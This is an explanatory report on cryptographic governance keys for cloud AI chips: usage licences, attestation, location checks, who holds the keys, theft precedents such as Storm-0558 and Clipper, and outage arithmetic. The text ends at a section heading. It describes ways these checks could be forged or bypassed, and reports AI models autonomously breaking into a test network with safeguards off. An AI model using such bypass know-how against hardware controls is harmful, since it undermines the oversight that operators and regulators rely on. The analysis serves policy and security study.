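# Security and Sovereignty Objections to Outside Control of Governance Keys on Cloud AI Chips

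## What a governance key on an AI chip does and who might hold it

Companies train and run large AI models on graphics processing units (GPUs), most of them from the American firm Nvidia, and on similar chips that some cloud companies design for themselves. Some researchers and policy groups have proposed using these chips to enforce rules about AI. Such a chip would accept a new rule, a permission to operate or a change to its own software only after a cryptographic check confirmed that the item had been signed with a particular secret key, called a governance key.

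Much of the dispute is about who holds the governance key. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposed giving it to the chip's manufacturer or a regulator, chiefly so that smuggled chips would stop working. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sketched a much broader system, in which a group of states could jointly set the rules for nearly all the world's data-centre AI chips. Both proposals give some control over machines that belong to someone else to an outside key holder, meaning a person or body that controls a governance key and is not the company operating the chips. Critics consider this a security weakness and, where the holder is foreign, a loss of sovereignty.

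### Signatures and the part of the chip that checks them

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and can give the public key to anyone. To sign a message, the owner computes a short string, the signature, from the private key and the message. Anyone with the public key can then check the signature against the message, and the check succeeds only if the signature came from the matching private key and that exact message. In the elliptic-curve schemes common in hardware, the private key is a large random number *d* and the public key is a point *Q = dG*, which the owner computes by adding a fixed point *G* on a curve to itself *d* times. Computing *Q* from *d* is quick, and the scheme's security depends on nobody having a practical way to compute *d* from *Q*.

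Digital signatures suit chips well. A chip that only checks signatures needs just the public key, so someone who takes it apart finds no secret inside, as Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. An attacker would have to steal the private key from wherever its holder keeps it. The checking circuit is also small, with around 40,000 transistors on a chip that may have 80 billion.

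The check has to happen before any other software can interfere with it, so a small, hard-to-alter part of the chip, called the root of trust, runs first at power-on. In a process called secure boot, it uses the chip maker's public key to check the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that operates the chip. If the signature is invalid, the chip does not start. A counter that can only go up records the oldest firmware version the chip will accept. Without it, an owner could reload an old, validly signed version with a known security flaw. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has both features, according to the product brief quoted in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024).

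In attestation, the chip uses its own private key to sign a report of its identity and the software it is running, and an outsider checks the signature against the matching public key. On the H100, this relies on keys that Nvidia fuses into the silicon at manufacture. The report can be trusted only if the chip's key stays secret, because anyone with a copy could sign false reports in the chip's name. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), a study of the walled-off areas inside processors that produce these reports, lists the assumptions that anyone relying on a report has to make, including that nobody holding the chip can extract its secrets cheaply and that the manufacturer does not know the attestation key.

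### A usage licence, step by step

A usage licence is a signed, time-limited permission without which a chip stops or slows down. The technical literature mostly calls the arrangement offline licensing. Petrie's designs of 2024 and 2025 differ in detail, but a cycle built from them looks roughly like this:

1. The chip powers on with an allowance of zero. It generates a fresh random number and puts it out together with its identity number.
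2. The owner passes both to the key holder. For chips that have no internet connection, e-mail or a web form would do.
3. The holder decides whether this owner may run this chip. If so, it writes a small file containing the identity number, the random number and an amount of permitted use, and signs the file with the governance key.
4. The chip tests the signature against the public key stored in it and compares both numbers with its own. If everything fits, it adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
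5. The chip runs and counts the allowance down. At zero it halts and asks again.

The identity number stops an owner from unlocking a thousand chips with one licence, and the random number stops the owner from reusing an old licence on the same chip. Petrie puts the chance that a new 128-bit random number repeats an earlier one at about 10⁻²⁵, even assuming 36 trillion earlier licences.

The simplest licence has an expiry date, which works only if the chip's owner cannot set back its clock. Petrie's 2024 design therefore counts clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. Its example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in a little under six days. Switching the chip off forfeits any unused cycles.

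The holder does not send a stop command at any point in the cycle, and could not rely on one because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block it. The only dependable kill switch (any mechanism by which someone other than the operator can disable a chip) is therefore for the holder to decline to renew. The chip cannot tell a deliberate refusal from a crashed server, a cut cable or a lost key, because it receives nothing in each case.

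### Reading, permitting and changing

An outsider's power over a fleet (all the AI chips one operator runs) depends on which operation the outsider controls through a key or other access.

The mildest power a governance key can give is to read information about a chip, through attestation or through location verification, which checks roughly where the chip is. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals do not get through data-centre walls and are easy to fake, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. The usual proposal is to time the chip's reply to a server at a known location. The server sends a challenge, the chip signs an answer, and the server measures the delay *t*. Nothing travels faster than light, so the chip can be at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within ten milliseconds puts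 it within 1,500 kilometres. Internet traffic is slower and takes detours, and Petrie and colleagues expect the method typically to identify only the country. An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by adding delay. Making it look nearer takes an unusually fast line or a copy of the chip's private key in a machine close to the server. Because the key might be copied, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying chips by their physical quirks instead of a stored key.

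Strictly speaking, reading information from a chip requires no governance key. The chip holds the secret key, and the outsider needs only a public key and a way to time the chip's responses. Someone who broke into the outsider's records would learn where chips are and what software they run, which may be sensitive, but could not use the records to stop any chips.

When a key is used to permit use of a chip, its holder's power depends heavily on what the licence covers, though narrow and broad licences could use identical cryptography. Petrie and colleagues describe licences that cover only very large training runs, so a refusal blocks those runs and leaves other uses unaffected. They also describe a licence required for any use of the chip, which they call "effectively a remote off-switch".

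The strongest power is to change the chip's firmware, because new firmware can rewrite the rest. Petrie's 2024 paper proposes a firmware update, perhaps within a year, that would add usage licences to chips already sold. The limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021 are a partial precedent, and Petrie thinks they were probably harder to build. In the 2024 design, the regulator's public key sits inside firmware that the manufacturer signs, so the manufacturer could replace the key in the next release. The regulator's authority would therefore last only as long as the manufacturer cooperated. Petrie's later design, an off-switch built into the chip's circuits, wires the public key into the silicon, where nobody can replace it, even if the matching private key is stolen.

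Small design choices can change what power a mechanism gives its holder. If a chip enters a restricted mode whenever it fails to confirm its location, whoever runs the landmark servers can shut it down by not answering, so a power to read the chip's location becomes a power to disable it. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a policy institute paper that supports location checks, mentions that regulators might later remotely lock down chips in restricted places. The Chip Security Act, a US bill, would require location checks, but its text, as quoted in CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, rules out reading the bill as requiring a kill switch. Control over updates can also become a power to disable. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip might have to install new firmware every three months or stop working, which would let whoever signs the firmware stop the chip by withholding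 an update, much as a licence issuer could by refusing a renewal.

### What exists already

| Power | On the market | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Attestation on the H100; Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service | Location checks by timed signals, as a legal requirement |
| Permitting | Intel On Demand, which sells licences for processor features | Licences from a regulator without which an AI chip stops |
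| Changing or disabling | Firmware that runs only with the chip maker's signature | Rule changes that need several states' signatures; off-switches in the circuits |

The capabilities in the reading row have developed fastest. Timed location checks have been demonstrated on H100s, according to Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. Fleet Intelligence, which Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) describes as a free service for monitoring the health and integrity of GPUs, became generally available in May 2026. By early December Nvidia was requiring cloud operators outside the United States to run it, according to Udinmwen's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026). Anadolu Ajansı's *Nvidia, ulusal güvenlik ve ihracat kontrollerine uyum programlarını genişletiyor* adds that customers can use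 the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control office.

Permission systems already exist commercially, but for other purposes. Intel On Demand lets customers pay to unlock functions of a processor they already own, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a licensing system already in use. It works between a seller and a willing buyer, but provides little evidence of how a licence check would hold up against an owner who wants to defeat it and can work on the chip in a laboratory. With that gap in mind, Ansari rated twenty mechanisms in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026). The paper rates software-based location checks as near-term, built-in off-switches as still needing research and development, and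 a scheme in which several parties must sign before a training run starts as speculative, with no prototype. CNAS had estimated that leading firms would need between 18 months and four years to make the hardware secure enough.

### Who might hold the key

The operator could hold the governance key. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) gives the example of Google, which already uses mechanisms of this family to confirm remotely that chips in its own data centres have not been compromised. This arrangement is adequate for security but weak as oversight, because an operator with the key can sign whatever permission it likes. Petrie and colleagues offer a partial solution they call a binding commitment, in which the operator locks its chips to a rule for a fixed period and the chips prove to others that the lock is on. The operator cannot lift the lock early, but it can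 decline to renew it.

The chip's designer could also hold the key, since it already signs the firmware and has servers that could deliver licences. Petrie's 2024 paper suggests having the designer deliver licences but probably not decide who gets them, because the bad publicity from refusing its own customers gives it a reason to approve them. A national regulator does not have that incentive. For location checks, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a Georgetown University research centre, recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the servers.

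An international body would suit an agreement between rival states, if they could find one they trusted. Petrie and colleagues think that would be extremely difficult, which is largely why they turn to joint control. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, describes a chip that accepts a new rule only when enough named parties have authorised it. One way to do this is with a threshold signature, which at least *k* of *n* key holders must help to make. The choice of *k* matters for licences because a single hostile government can switch a chip off by refusing to sign if every government on a list must sign, but not if any one of them can issue the licence.

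Proponents want someone other than the operator to hold the key, mainly because the operator is the party being checked. Chip security has traditionally protected users from attackers, but O'Gara and colleagues note that here the users could be the attackers. They add that firms racing to release products may skimp on safety, and that government bodies face less of that pressure. Existing rules rely heavily on the operator's word. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and Britain all lack an independent technical way to verify a company's account of how much computing it used to train a model. Export controls have the same problem. CNAS recounts a case in which a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, bought 2,400 AI chips through a reseller, installed them in a local data centre long enough to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China.

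Sellers and operators could also benefit, because a chip that an exporter could later switch off might be allowed into countries that would otherwise face a blanket ban.

These arguments support reading information from a chip more strongly than they support controlling whether it may run. In the Malaysian case, a location check would have shown inspectors where to look. A licence would have gone further by disabling the chips in China. That would have been useful because nobody expected a Chinese buyer to answer to an American court. Petrie and colleagues similarly justify automatic enforcement by pointing to terrorists, who are indifferent to punishment, and powerful states, which can resist it. A large cloud company operating at home is in neither position, since it has assets, a legal department and a licence to lose. The case for giving someone else the power to halt its chips therefore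 needs another premise, such as that the harm would come too fast for fines to matter.

### Four objections

The key can be stolen. A key that works on thousands or millions of chips is a more valuable target than the key to a single chip, and the computers and staff that guard it add to the attack surface, the points at which an attacker can try to get in. A thief with the licence key can issue unlimited valid licences, which defeats the restriction. A stolen firmware key is worse for the operator because it can make altered software look genuine to the chip. Petrie lists both among the attacks that a licensing scheme must survive.

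A governance key can also cause outages. A fail-closed chip stops when it cannot complete a check, so a fleet of them depends on the holder's servers, the network in between and the continued existence of the key. Any of these could be a single point of failure, a component whose breakdown stops the whole system. Petrie writes that, in the extreme case, an attacker who destroyed every copy of the licence key would disable the chips permanently. A fail-open chip keeps running when a check does not complete. This removes the danger but also most of the enforcement, because an owner could escape the rule by disconnecting the chip from the network.

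A third objection is that the holder might misuse the key, even if the key is secure and the servers stay up. Petrie and colleagues concede that whoever sets the rules for the chips "can also very cheaply exert great power" over their use, and that a worldwide regime would have significant potential for abuse. A regulator could refuse licences to a firm it dislikes, or stretch a safety rule to cover lawful work. If the holder can only read information from the chips, the worry is surveillance, which O’Gara and colleagues also raise. CNAS, though it favours the technology, brings up the Clipper chip, a US National Security Agency device from the 1990s with built-in access to private data for government officials.

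The last objection applies even if the key holder has no bad intent. The holder must obey the laws of the country where it is based, and a government that can order it to withhold licences or sign a special version of the firmware can affect every chip the key governs, including chips in other countries. Ansari regards this, ahead of the engineering, as the main obstacle to remote disablement, because such concentrated authority is a "single point of geopolitical leverage" that many states will not accept. Part of this problem exists without any governance scheme, since an H100 in Frankfurt or Riyadh already runs only firmware signed by Nvidia, an American company.

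## How an outside key can be stolen or misused

An outside key holder that issued usage licences would need a safe place to store the key, a device that signs with it, staff to run the device, a procedure for deciding what to sign, a way to get signed messages to the chips, and code or circuitry on each chip to read them. An attacker could target any of these, and all of them would be in addition to the similar systems that the chip's maker already runs for its firmware.

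### Where an attacker could get in

Organisations usually keep valuable signing keys in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that signs what it receives and never releases the key. Under the strictest arrangement, they keep the box off every network and bring it out only for scheduled ceremonies with several people present. That suits a firmware key, which may sign a handful of releases a year. But with the six-day licence in Petrie's example, a million chips running continuously would need about two new signatures every second, far too many to sign by ceremony. The holder of a licence key therefore has to connect the box to a server that handles requests automatically, and an intruder who controls the server can get licences signed without seeing the key. Year-long licences would cut the load to about one signature every thirty seconds, but a smuggled chip could then run for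 up to a year before it stopped.

An attacker could also bribe or threaten an employee who approves licences, and the resulting signature would be identical to one given honestly. Intruders can instead tamper with what the key holder signs. In 2020 the American software company SolarWinds signed and shipped updates that hackers had altered to include a backdoor, a hidden way into a system that bypasses its normal controls. The signatures were valid, and as many as 18,000 customers installed the updates.

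Someone who intercepts a licence on its way from the key holder to the chips gains little, because a licence is a signed file that contains no secret. If they alter the file, the chip rejects it. In Petrie's designs the operator can pass licences along by e-mail, so the holder needs no connection into the data centre. Schemes that require a live link, such as timed location checks, are riskier because the operator has to keep a connection open to machines it might otherwise isolate.

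A mistake in the part of the chip that reads the key holder's messages could let in an attacker who has no key. How likely this is depends on the design, and Ansari compares several. In Petrie's off-switch, up to 10,000 small circuits spread across the chip each check licences independently. Their single fixed job leaves little to exploit remotely, but they have no tamper-proof boundary around them. The flexible system of Petrie and colleagues puts the check in a separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This is easier to protect physically, but the processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, so an intruder who took it over might be able to read or block everything that passes through. The cheapest option is to reuse the performance counters already in Nvidia's chips. Ansari considers it the weakest against an adversary, because firmware can reach the counters and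 they were designed for debugging.

Researchers have also shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat attestation on several widely used processors.

### What each power is worth to a thief

A thief who steals only a regulator's records could learn about many operators at once. A list of firmware versions would show which sites still run software with known flaws, but the thief would still have to break into each site separately.

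A thief with the licence key could sell forged licences to smugglers, but the operator would lose very little. A licence in Petrie's design can only add to a chip's allowance, so a forged one cannot stop a chip that is running lawfully. This protection depends on the message format, because if the chips also accept signed cancellations, a thief could use the same key to shut down the whole fleet.

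A thief with a key that can sign firmware could disable chips in large numbers. The damage could be permanent if the malicious firmware also raised the counter that blocks old versions to its highest value, because the chips would then reject every genuine release. An intelligence service would probably prefer firmware that secretly copied AI models or customers' data.

The thief still has to get the file onto the chips. An operator normally decides which firmware to install, so the thief would need access to the operator's network, help from a corrupt employee or control of the operator's source of updates. If chips installed the key holder's rule changes automatically, that obstacle would disappear.

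### Thefts and failures of similar systems

No governance key for AI chips is in use, so the evidence comes from comparable systems. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of officials and private-sector experts, describes the best-documented theft in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). In May and June 2023, Storm-0558, a hacking group affiliated with China, used a stolen signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to sign tokens, which tell a mail server who the user is. With a copy of the key, the group could make a token for anyone. It entered mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, including those of the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and downloaded about 60,000 e-mails from the State Department alone.

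The stolen key should have worked only for consumer e-mail. But Microsoft had published a common list of valid keys for its consumer and business systems, and had not properly updated the software meant to distinguish them. The key therefore gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's business e-mail service. A governance key has the same weakness if its limits exist only in a policy document. The chip itself must reject firmware signed with a key meant for licences, and a bug in that check would let the licence key approve firmware too, making it as dangerous as the firmware key.

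Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys of this type by hand, but stopped that year after a major cloud outage linked to the process. The holder of a governance key would be similarly tempted to stop replacing keys, since a botched change could leave chips unable to accept new licences.

The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion, using an alert its analysts had written for a detailed access log that came only with a premium subscription. Microsoft then pursued 46 hypotheses about the theft, but nine months later it still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key. Forged chip licences could be even harder to notice, because a chip without an internet connection would accept one and keep running, and the key holder would have no record of it.

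Microsoft invalidated the key about a week after the State Department's warning. This appears to have ended the group's access, because Microsoft controlled the servers that checked the tokens. A chip regulator might lack this advantage, since it could not take an equivalent step if its public key were wired into a million chips.

Microsoft operated the mail service itself, so the case does not show that outsiders guard keys worse than operators do. The Cyber Safety Review Board called the intrusion preventable and found that other cloud companies had security controls that Microsoft lacked. Even rich technology companies evidently differ a good deal in how well they guard keys, and a new regulator with a small staff would have to match the better ones from its first day.

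The 2011 theft from the security company RSA is closer to the situation of an outside key holder. RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that computed a new login code every minute or so from the time and a secret number called a seed. RSA kept copies of its customers' seeds, and attackers stole seeds when tens of millions of people were using the tokens. Within months, someone used the stolen information to attack the American defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the attack. RSA offered to replace customers' tokens, and its parent company, EMC, set aside about $66 million to cover the resulting costs.

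A governance key would avoid part of this problem. The server that checks a SecurID code needs the same seed as the token, so the secret must exist in at least two places, but a chip needs only the public key to check a signature. The comparison fits attestation better, because a chip maker that kept copies of the attestation keys it fuses into its chips would have a database much like RSA's. Replacing the chips would also be far harder than replacing cheap tokens, because an AI chip may cost tens of thousands of dollars.

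The same people may have carried out both thefts. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the security industry links Storm-0558 to the SecurID theft and to a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Google told the Board that the group behind the 2009 campaign had looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who worked on it and the places where companies managed their keys. A body that held a governance key for much of the world's AI hardware should expect the same kind of targeting, including attempts to identify its employees.

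Another group of Chinese state hackers, which Microsoft named Salt Typhoon, broke into American telephone and internet companies. A 1994 US law requires these companies to build the capacity for court-ordered wiretaps into their networks. In November 2024 the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, announced that the hackers had stolen customers' call records, intercepted the communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics, and copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests. The White House counted nine affected companies by the end of that year. CISA then advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which prevents the phone company, and therefore anyone using its wiretap system, from reading the messages.

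Critics of governance keys can fairly cite this as a case in which foreign spies benefited from access that a government had demanded for itself. It is weaker evidence that such access lets intruders in, since public accounts do not establish that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems, which they seem to have reached after getting into the wider networks. The more cautious lesson is that an access system is a valuable target for anyone already inside the network.

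The Clipper chip failed in a different way. The US government announced it in 1993 to encrypt telephone calls while still letting officials listen with legal authority. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. At the start of a call, the chip sent a 128-bit block of data from which officials could recover the key for that call. The receiving chip checked this block before decrypting anything, but the check relied on a checksum of only 16 bits.

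In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that a user could get around the Clipper chip's key escrow system, which attached a block of data to each call so that officials could decrypt it. The chip checked the block with a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values, so a random block would pass about once in 65,536 tries. Blaze's prototype could test a block in roughly 38 milliseconds and would find a false one that passed in about 42 minutes on average. The chips would then encrypt the call normally, but officials couldn't use the block to decrypt it. Few people outside government ever bought Clipper devices, and the government soon gave up on the plan.

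NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* cites Clipper as a government backdoor that created vulnerabilities for adversaries to exploit. But the flaw Blaze found let users escape the government's access. It did not expose anyone's calls, and there is no public record of anyone stealing the stored keys. For chip governance, the flaw is mainly a warning that a small design error can defeat the enforcement. This particular error is easy to avoid, since guessing a valid elliptic-curve signature is practically impossible.

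### A new way in or a second approval

Supporters of governance keys can reply that AI chips already depend on their maker's firmware key, and that a thief who stole Nvidia's could do most of the damage described above. Operators accept that risk because unsigned firmware would be worse. The relevant risk is therefore the amount a governance key would add, which depends on how the chip's designer connects the two keys.

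| Arrangement | What an attacker who controls only the outside holder could do | Change from today |
|---|---|---|
| Either the maker or the outside holder can sign firmware | Sign any firmware | A new way in |
| The maker must sign whatever the outside holder orders | Send the maker false orders | A new way in through the maker's signing process |
| The maker signs firmware and the outside holder signs only licences | Forge licences or withhold them | No new way to alter the chip if the licence-reading part is sound |
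| Both must sign firmware | Block updates | A required second approval |

As an invented example, suppose that in a given year the maker has a 1 per cent chance of losing control of its key and the outside holder has a 2 per cent chance. If either key is enough to sign firmware, the chance that an attacker can sign it is about 3 per cent (1 − (0.99 × 0.98)). If firmware needs both signatures, the chance is 0.02 per cent (0.01 × 0.02), which is fifty times lower than with the maker's key alone, so requiring the outside holder's signature as well makes the operator safer from malicious firmware.

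Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the thefts are independent, and they might not be. The same hackers could target both organisations, which might also use the same brand of security module or cloud provider. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a single event that exposed both keys, the risk could not fall below 0.5 per cent, and the second signature would only about halve it. Splitting one key among several holders has the same problem.

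A required second signature would also stop the manufacturer from removing the regulator's key in its next firmware release, as it could in Petrie's 2024 scheme. But when somebody finds a serious flaw in the firmware, the operator would have to wait longer for a fix, because a second organisation must approve the patch while attackers study the flaw.

Critics are right that an outside key always adds a target, since someone has to guard it. Their stronger claim, that an outside key makes the chips themselves easier to take over, is true for the first two arrangements in the table but false for a required second signature. For a licence key, whether the claim is true depends on whether the designers kept the licence-reading part simple and separate from the firmware.

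### Cheaper break-ins

Test results from 2026 make it doubtful that only a few governments have the skill and patience to break into a well-defended key holder, as a regulator could assume until recently. The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company. By December, two OpenAI models had solved a much harder range called Zero Energy in every completed run, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

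The AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a company network whose designers had worked through the likely threats, put the design through a security review, and not planted a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in without human help in all 12 attempts. Its quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and an estimated $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt.

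The conditions favoured the attacker, GPT-6.2 Astra, because OpenAI's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra consistently found and exploited serious vulnerabilities across a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. It scored 100 per cent on simulated network attacks but 52 per cent on tests of evasion, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51. The models have therefore become much better at breaking in but hardly better at avoiding detection, which makes monitoring by alert staff more valuable.

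For a key holder, the cost of an attack may matter more than its success rate. At 50 dollars a run, or even many times that, an attacker can keep trying, and can try every organisation in the chain: the regulator, the company that supplies its security modules and the contractor that maintains its licence server. The network that the AI models defeated resembled the office systems of an ordinary well-run organisation, and a regulator's staff would use such systems to read applications and approve licences. A firmware key could be kept out of reach in an offline vault, but a licence key that signs twice a second would have to stay online.

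Other companies and governments expect attacks of this kind soon. In August 2026, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). After the Zero Energy results, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). Chip makers and cloud operators face the same attackers. Easier intrusion raises the risk to every key, which strengthens both the case against adding a key that works on its own and the case for requiring a second key.

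### If someone can calculate the key

An attacker who can calculate a private key from its public key does not need to steal it. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards agency. Those standards specify newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies had allowed several years to move their own systems to these methods, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

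The US government advises switching faster to post-quantum cryptography, which replaces older public-key methods such as RSA and elliptic-curve signatures. The weaknesses are therefore probably in one or more of the older methods, though it is not publicly known whether they would help anyone forge a signature.

Chip security relies heavily on those older methods. As Ansari notes, the licence circuits in Petrie's off-switch use ECDSA, the most common elliptic-curve signature, and keep the public key in mask ROM, whose contents the factory fixes permanently. Petrie and colleagues recommend basing their separate processor on an open-source root of trust such as OpenTitan or Caliptra. Both check firmware with ECDSA, and their developers have added post-quantum signatures alongside it. Nvidia's H100 also signs its attestation reports with an elliptic-curve key.

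If ECDSA were broken, anyone could take the public key from a single chip, compute the private key and issue licences for every chip of that type. The failure would be permanent if the public key were wired into the silicon, as in Petrie's off-switch. A key stored in firmware could in principle be replaced, but the chip would have to check the replacement with the maker's own firmware key, which may use the same broken algorithm.

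The National Security Agency's December advisory deals with this problem for American national security systems. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the advisory tells organisations to list the public-key algorithms they use and to sort through equipment they cannot patch. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. *The NSA Urges Faster PQC Migration* (Ishikiriyama, 2026), an announcement from a company that sells such software, lists firmware signing and hardware roots of trust among the top priorities.

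It is hard to choose a replacement that can safely stay in silicon for a decade. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature, relies on the mathematics of lattices, which Anthropic weakened in separate research published the week of the advisory. Otto reports that the method does not break ML-DSA in practice but has left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in it over the long run. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company had used Claude in July to significantly weaken HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature not yet in use.

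ML-DSA also needs a lot of circuit space. The public key in its strongest version is 2,592 bytes, or 20,736 bits. At about one transistor per bit, storing it would use about half of the 40,000 transistors that Petrie allows for each checking circuit. A circuit could instead store a short hash of the key and receive the full key with each licence, but it would still need room for the lattice arithmetic.

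Signatures built only from hash functions, which turn any file into a short fingerprint, rest on simpler and older assumptions. One of them, LMS, has a public key of just 56 bytes and is already available for signing firmware. Its main drawback is a fixed supply of one-time keys, which the signer must never use twice because reuse could let an attacker forge signatures. The largest single LMS key can sign about 33.5 million times (2²⁵). That is effectively unlimited for a firmware key, but a licence key serving a million chips at two signatures a second would run out in 194 days. The signer can get more signatures by chaining several LMS keys together, though a restored backup might still sign with one-time keys that the original had already used.

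Another hash-based standard, SLH-DSA, needs no such counting, and its smallest signatures are about eight kilobytes, short enough to e-mail. A designer could build two public keys into the chip, one for ECDSA and one for a hash-based method, and make the chip require both signatures on every licence and firmware file. A forger would then have to break both methods, which rely on unrelated mathematics. The holder would still need to store the two private keys separately, because a thief who stole both could sign files without breaking either method.

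## How a failed licence check can stop a fleet

An operator's chips can stop because the key holder fails to issue usage licences on time, even if nobody steals a governance key. This happens only with fail-closed chips, since fail-open chips keep running when a check does not complete.

Fail-open licences cannot restrain a smuggler, who can disconnect the chip from the network, but they have some use against a large cloud company at a known address. If 100,000 of its chips stopped requesting licences, the regulator would notice and could send inspectors. But the regulator would then be relying on the law to stop the chips, and missing attestation reports would have given it the same warning.

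A fail-closed licence stops a smuggled chip if it isn't renewed, but an accident that prevents the key holder from renewing licences stops lawfully used chips too. Designers can soften this with a grace period, which has the same effect on timing as a longer licence. A one-day licence with six days' grace lets a chip run for a week without contact from the key holder.

### How much of the fleet stops

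Suppose each licence lasts for a time *L*, the holder's server is down for a shorter time *D*, and expiry times are evenly staggered across the fleet. If chips request a new licence only when the old one expires, the outage stops every chip whose licence expires during it, which is a share *D/L* of the fleet. With 24-hour licences, a seven-hour outage stops 7/24 of the chips, or 29 per cent. With 30-day licences, it stops about 1 per cent.

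The chips stop one by one, so a stopped chip loses half the outage on average. Across the whole fleet, the average loss per chip is *D*/*L* × *D*/2, or *D*²/(2*L*), which is about one hour in the 24-hour example. Because the loss grows with the square of *D*, the fleet loses as much computing time in one 14-hour outage as in four seven-hour ones.

These averages understate the harm to large training runs, where thousands of chips work in step and one stopped chip can hold up the rest. In a run on 1,000 chips with staggered 30-day licences, a licence expires every 43 minutes on average, so a seven-hour outage would stop about ten chips and almost certainly interrupt the run. The operator would do better to have all the run's licences expire together. The outage would then have about a 1 per cent chance of interrupting the run, although it would stop every chip if it did.

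Early renewal removes much of the problem. If each chip requests a new licence halfway through the old one, every chip has at least *L*/2 left when an outage begins, and none stops until *D* exceeds *L*/2. The share stopped is then 2*D/L* − 1, which reaches 100 per cent when the outage has lasted as long as a licence. A 24-hour licence would keep the whole fleet running through a seven-hour outage, and a 30-day licence would keep it running through two weeks. However, the holder has to sign twice as many licences. For a million chips on Petrie's six-day licences, that is about four a second instead of two.

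Long licences slow down enforcement. If a regulator withdraws permission just after a chip has renewed, the chip can run for another full licence term, *L*. When chips renew at expiry, the average wait before a chip stops is *L*/2. When they renew halfway through the term, the average rises to three-quarters of *L*, because every chip always has at least half its licence left. Every renewal schedule involves this trade-off, because a chip that can run for 15 days without contact with the holder can also run for 15 days after the holder has refused to renew its licence.

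How much delay a regulator can accept depends on the purpose of the licence. A smuggled chip may have years of useful life, so an extra month makes little difference. A large training run may take a few months, so a barred developer could finish a good part of one in 30 days. To halt a dangerous AI system in an emergency, a regulator would need licences lasting hours or minutes. A one-hour licence renewed halfway through would give the holder 30 minutes to repair any fault before chips began to stop. This is a problem for supporters of licences. Their argument for letting an outsider halt a law-abiding cloud company's chips relies on harm that comes too fast for fines to matter, so it calls for the short licences that are most likely to cause outages.

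The calculation also assumes that the chips stay switched on, because a chip in Petrie's 2024 design loses its allowance when it loses power. If a data centre lost power while the holder's server was down, none of its chips could restart, however recently they had renewed. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a power failure at a Google data centre in London that disrupted cloud services for about six hours that October. A power cut would also undo the staggering, since all the chips would renew when power returned and their licences would then expire together.

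A key holder could stagger the expiry times again by varying licence lengths at random. A designer could also make chips retain their allowance through a power cut, but would then have to stop owners from restoring an earlier, larger allowance.

### Nvidia's licences for shared GPUs

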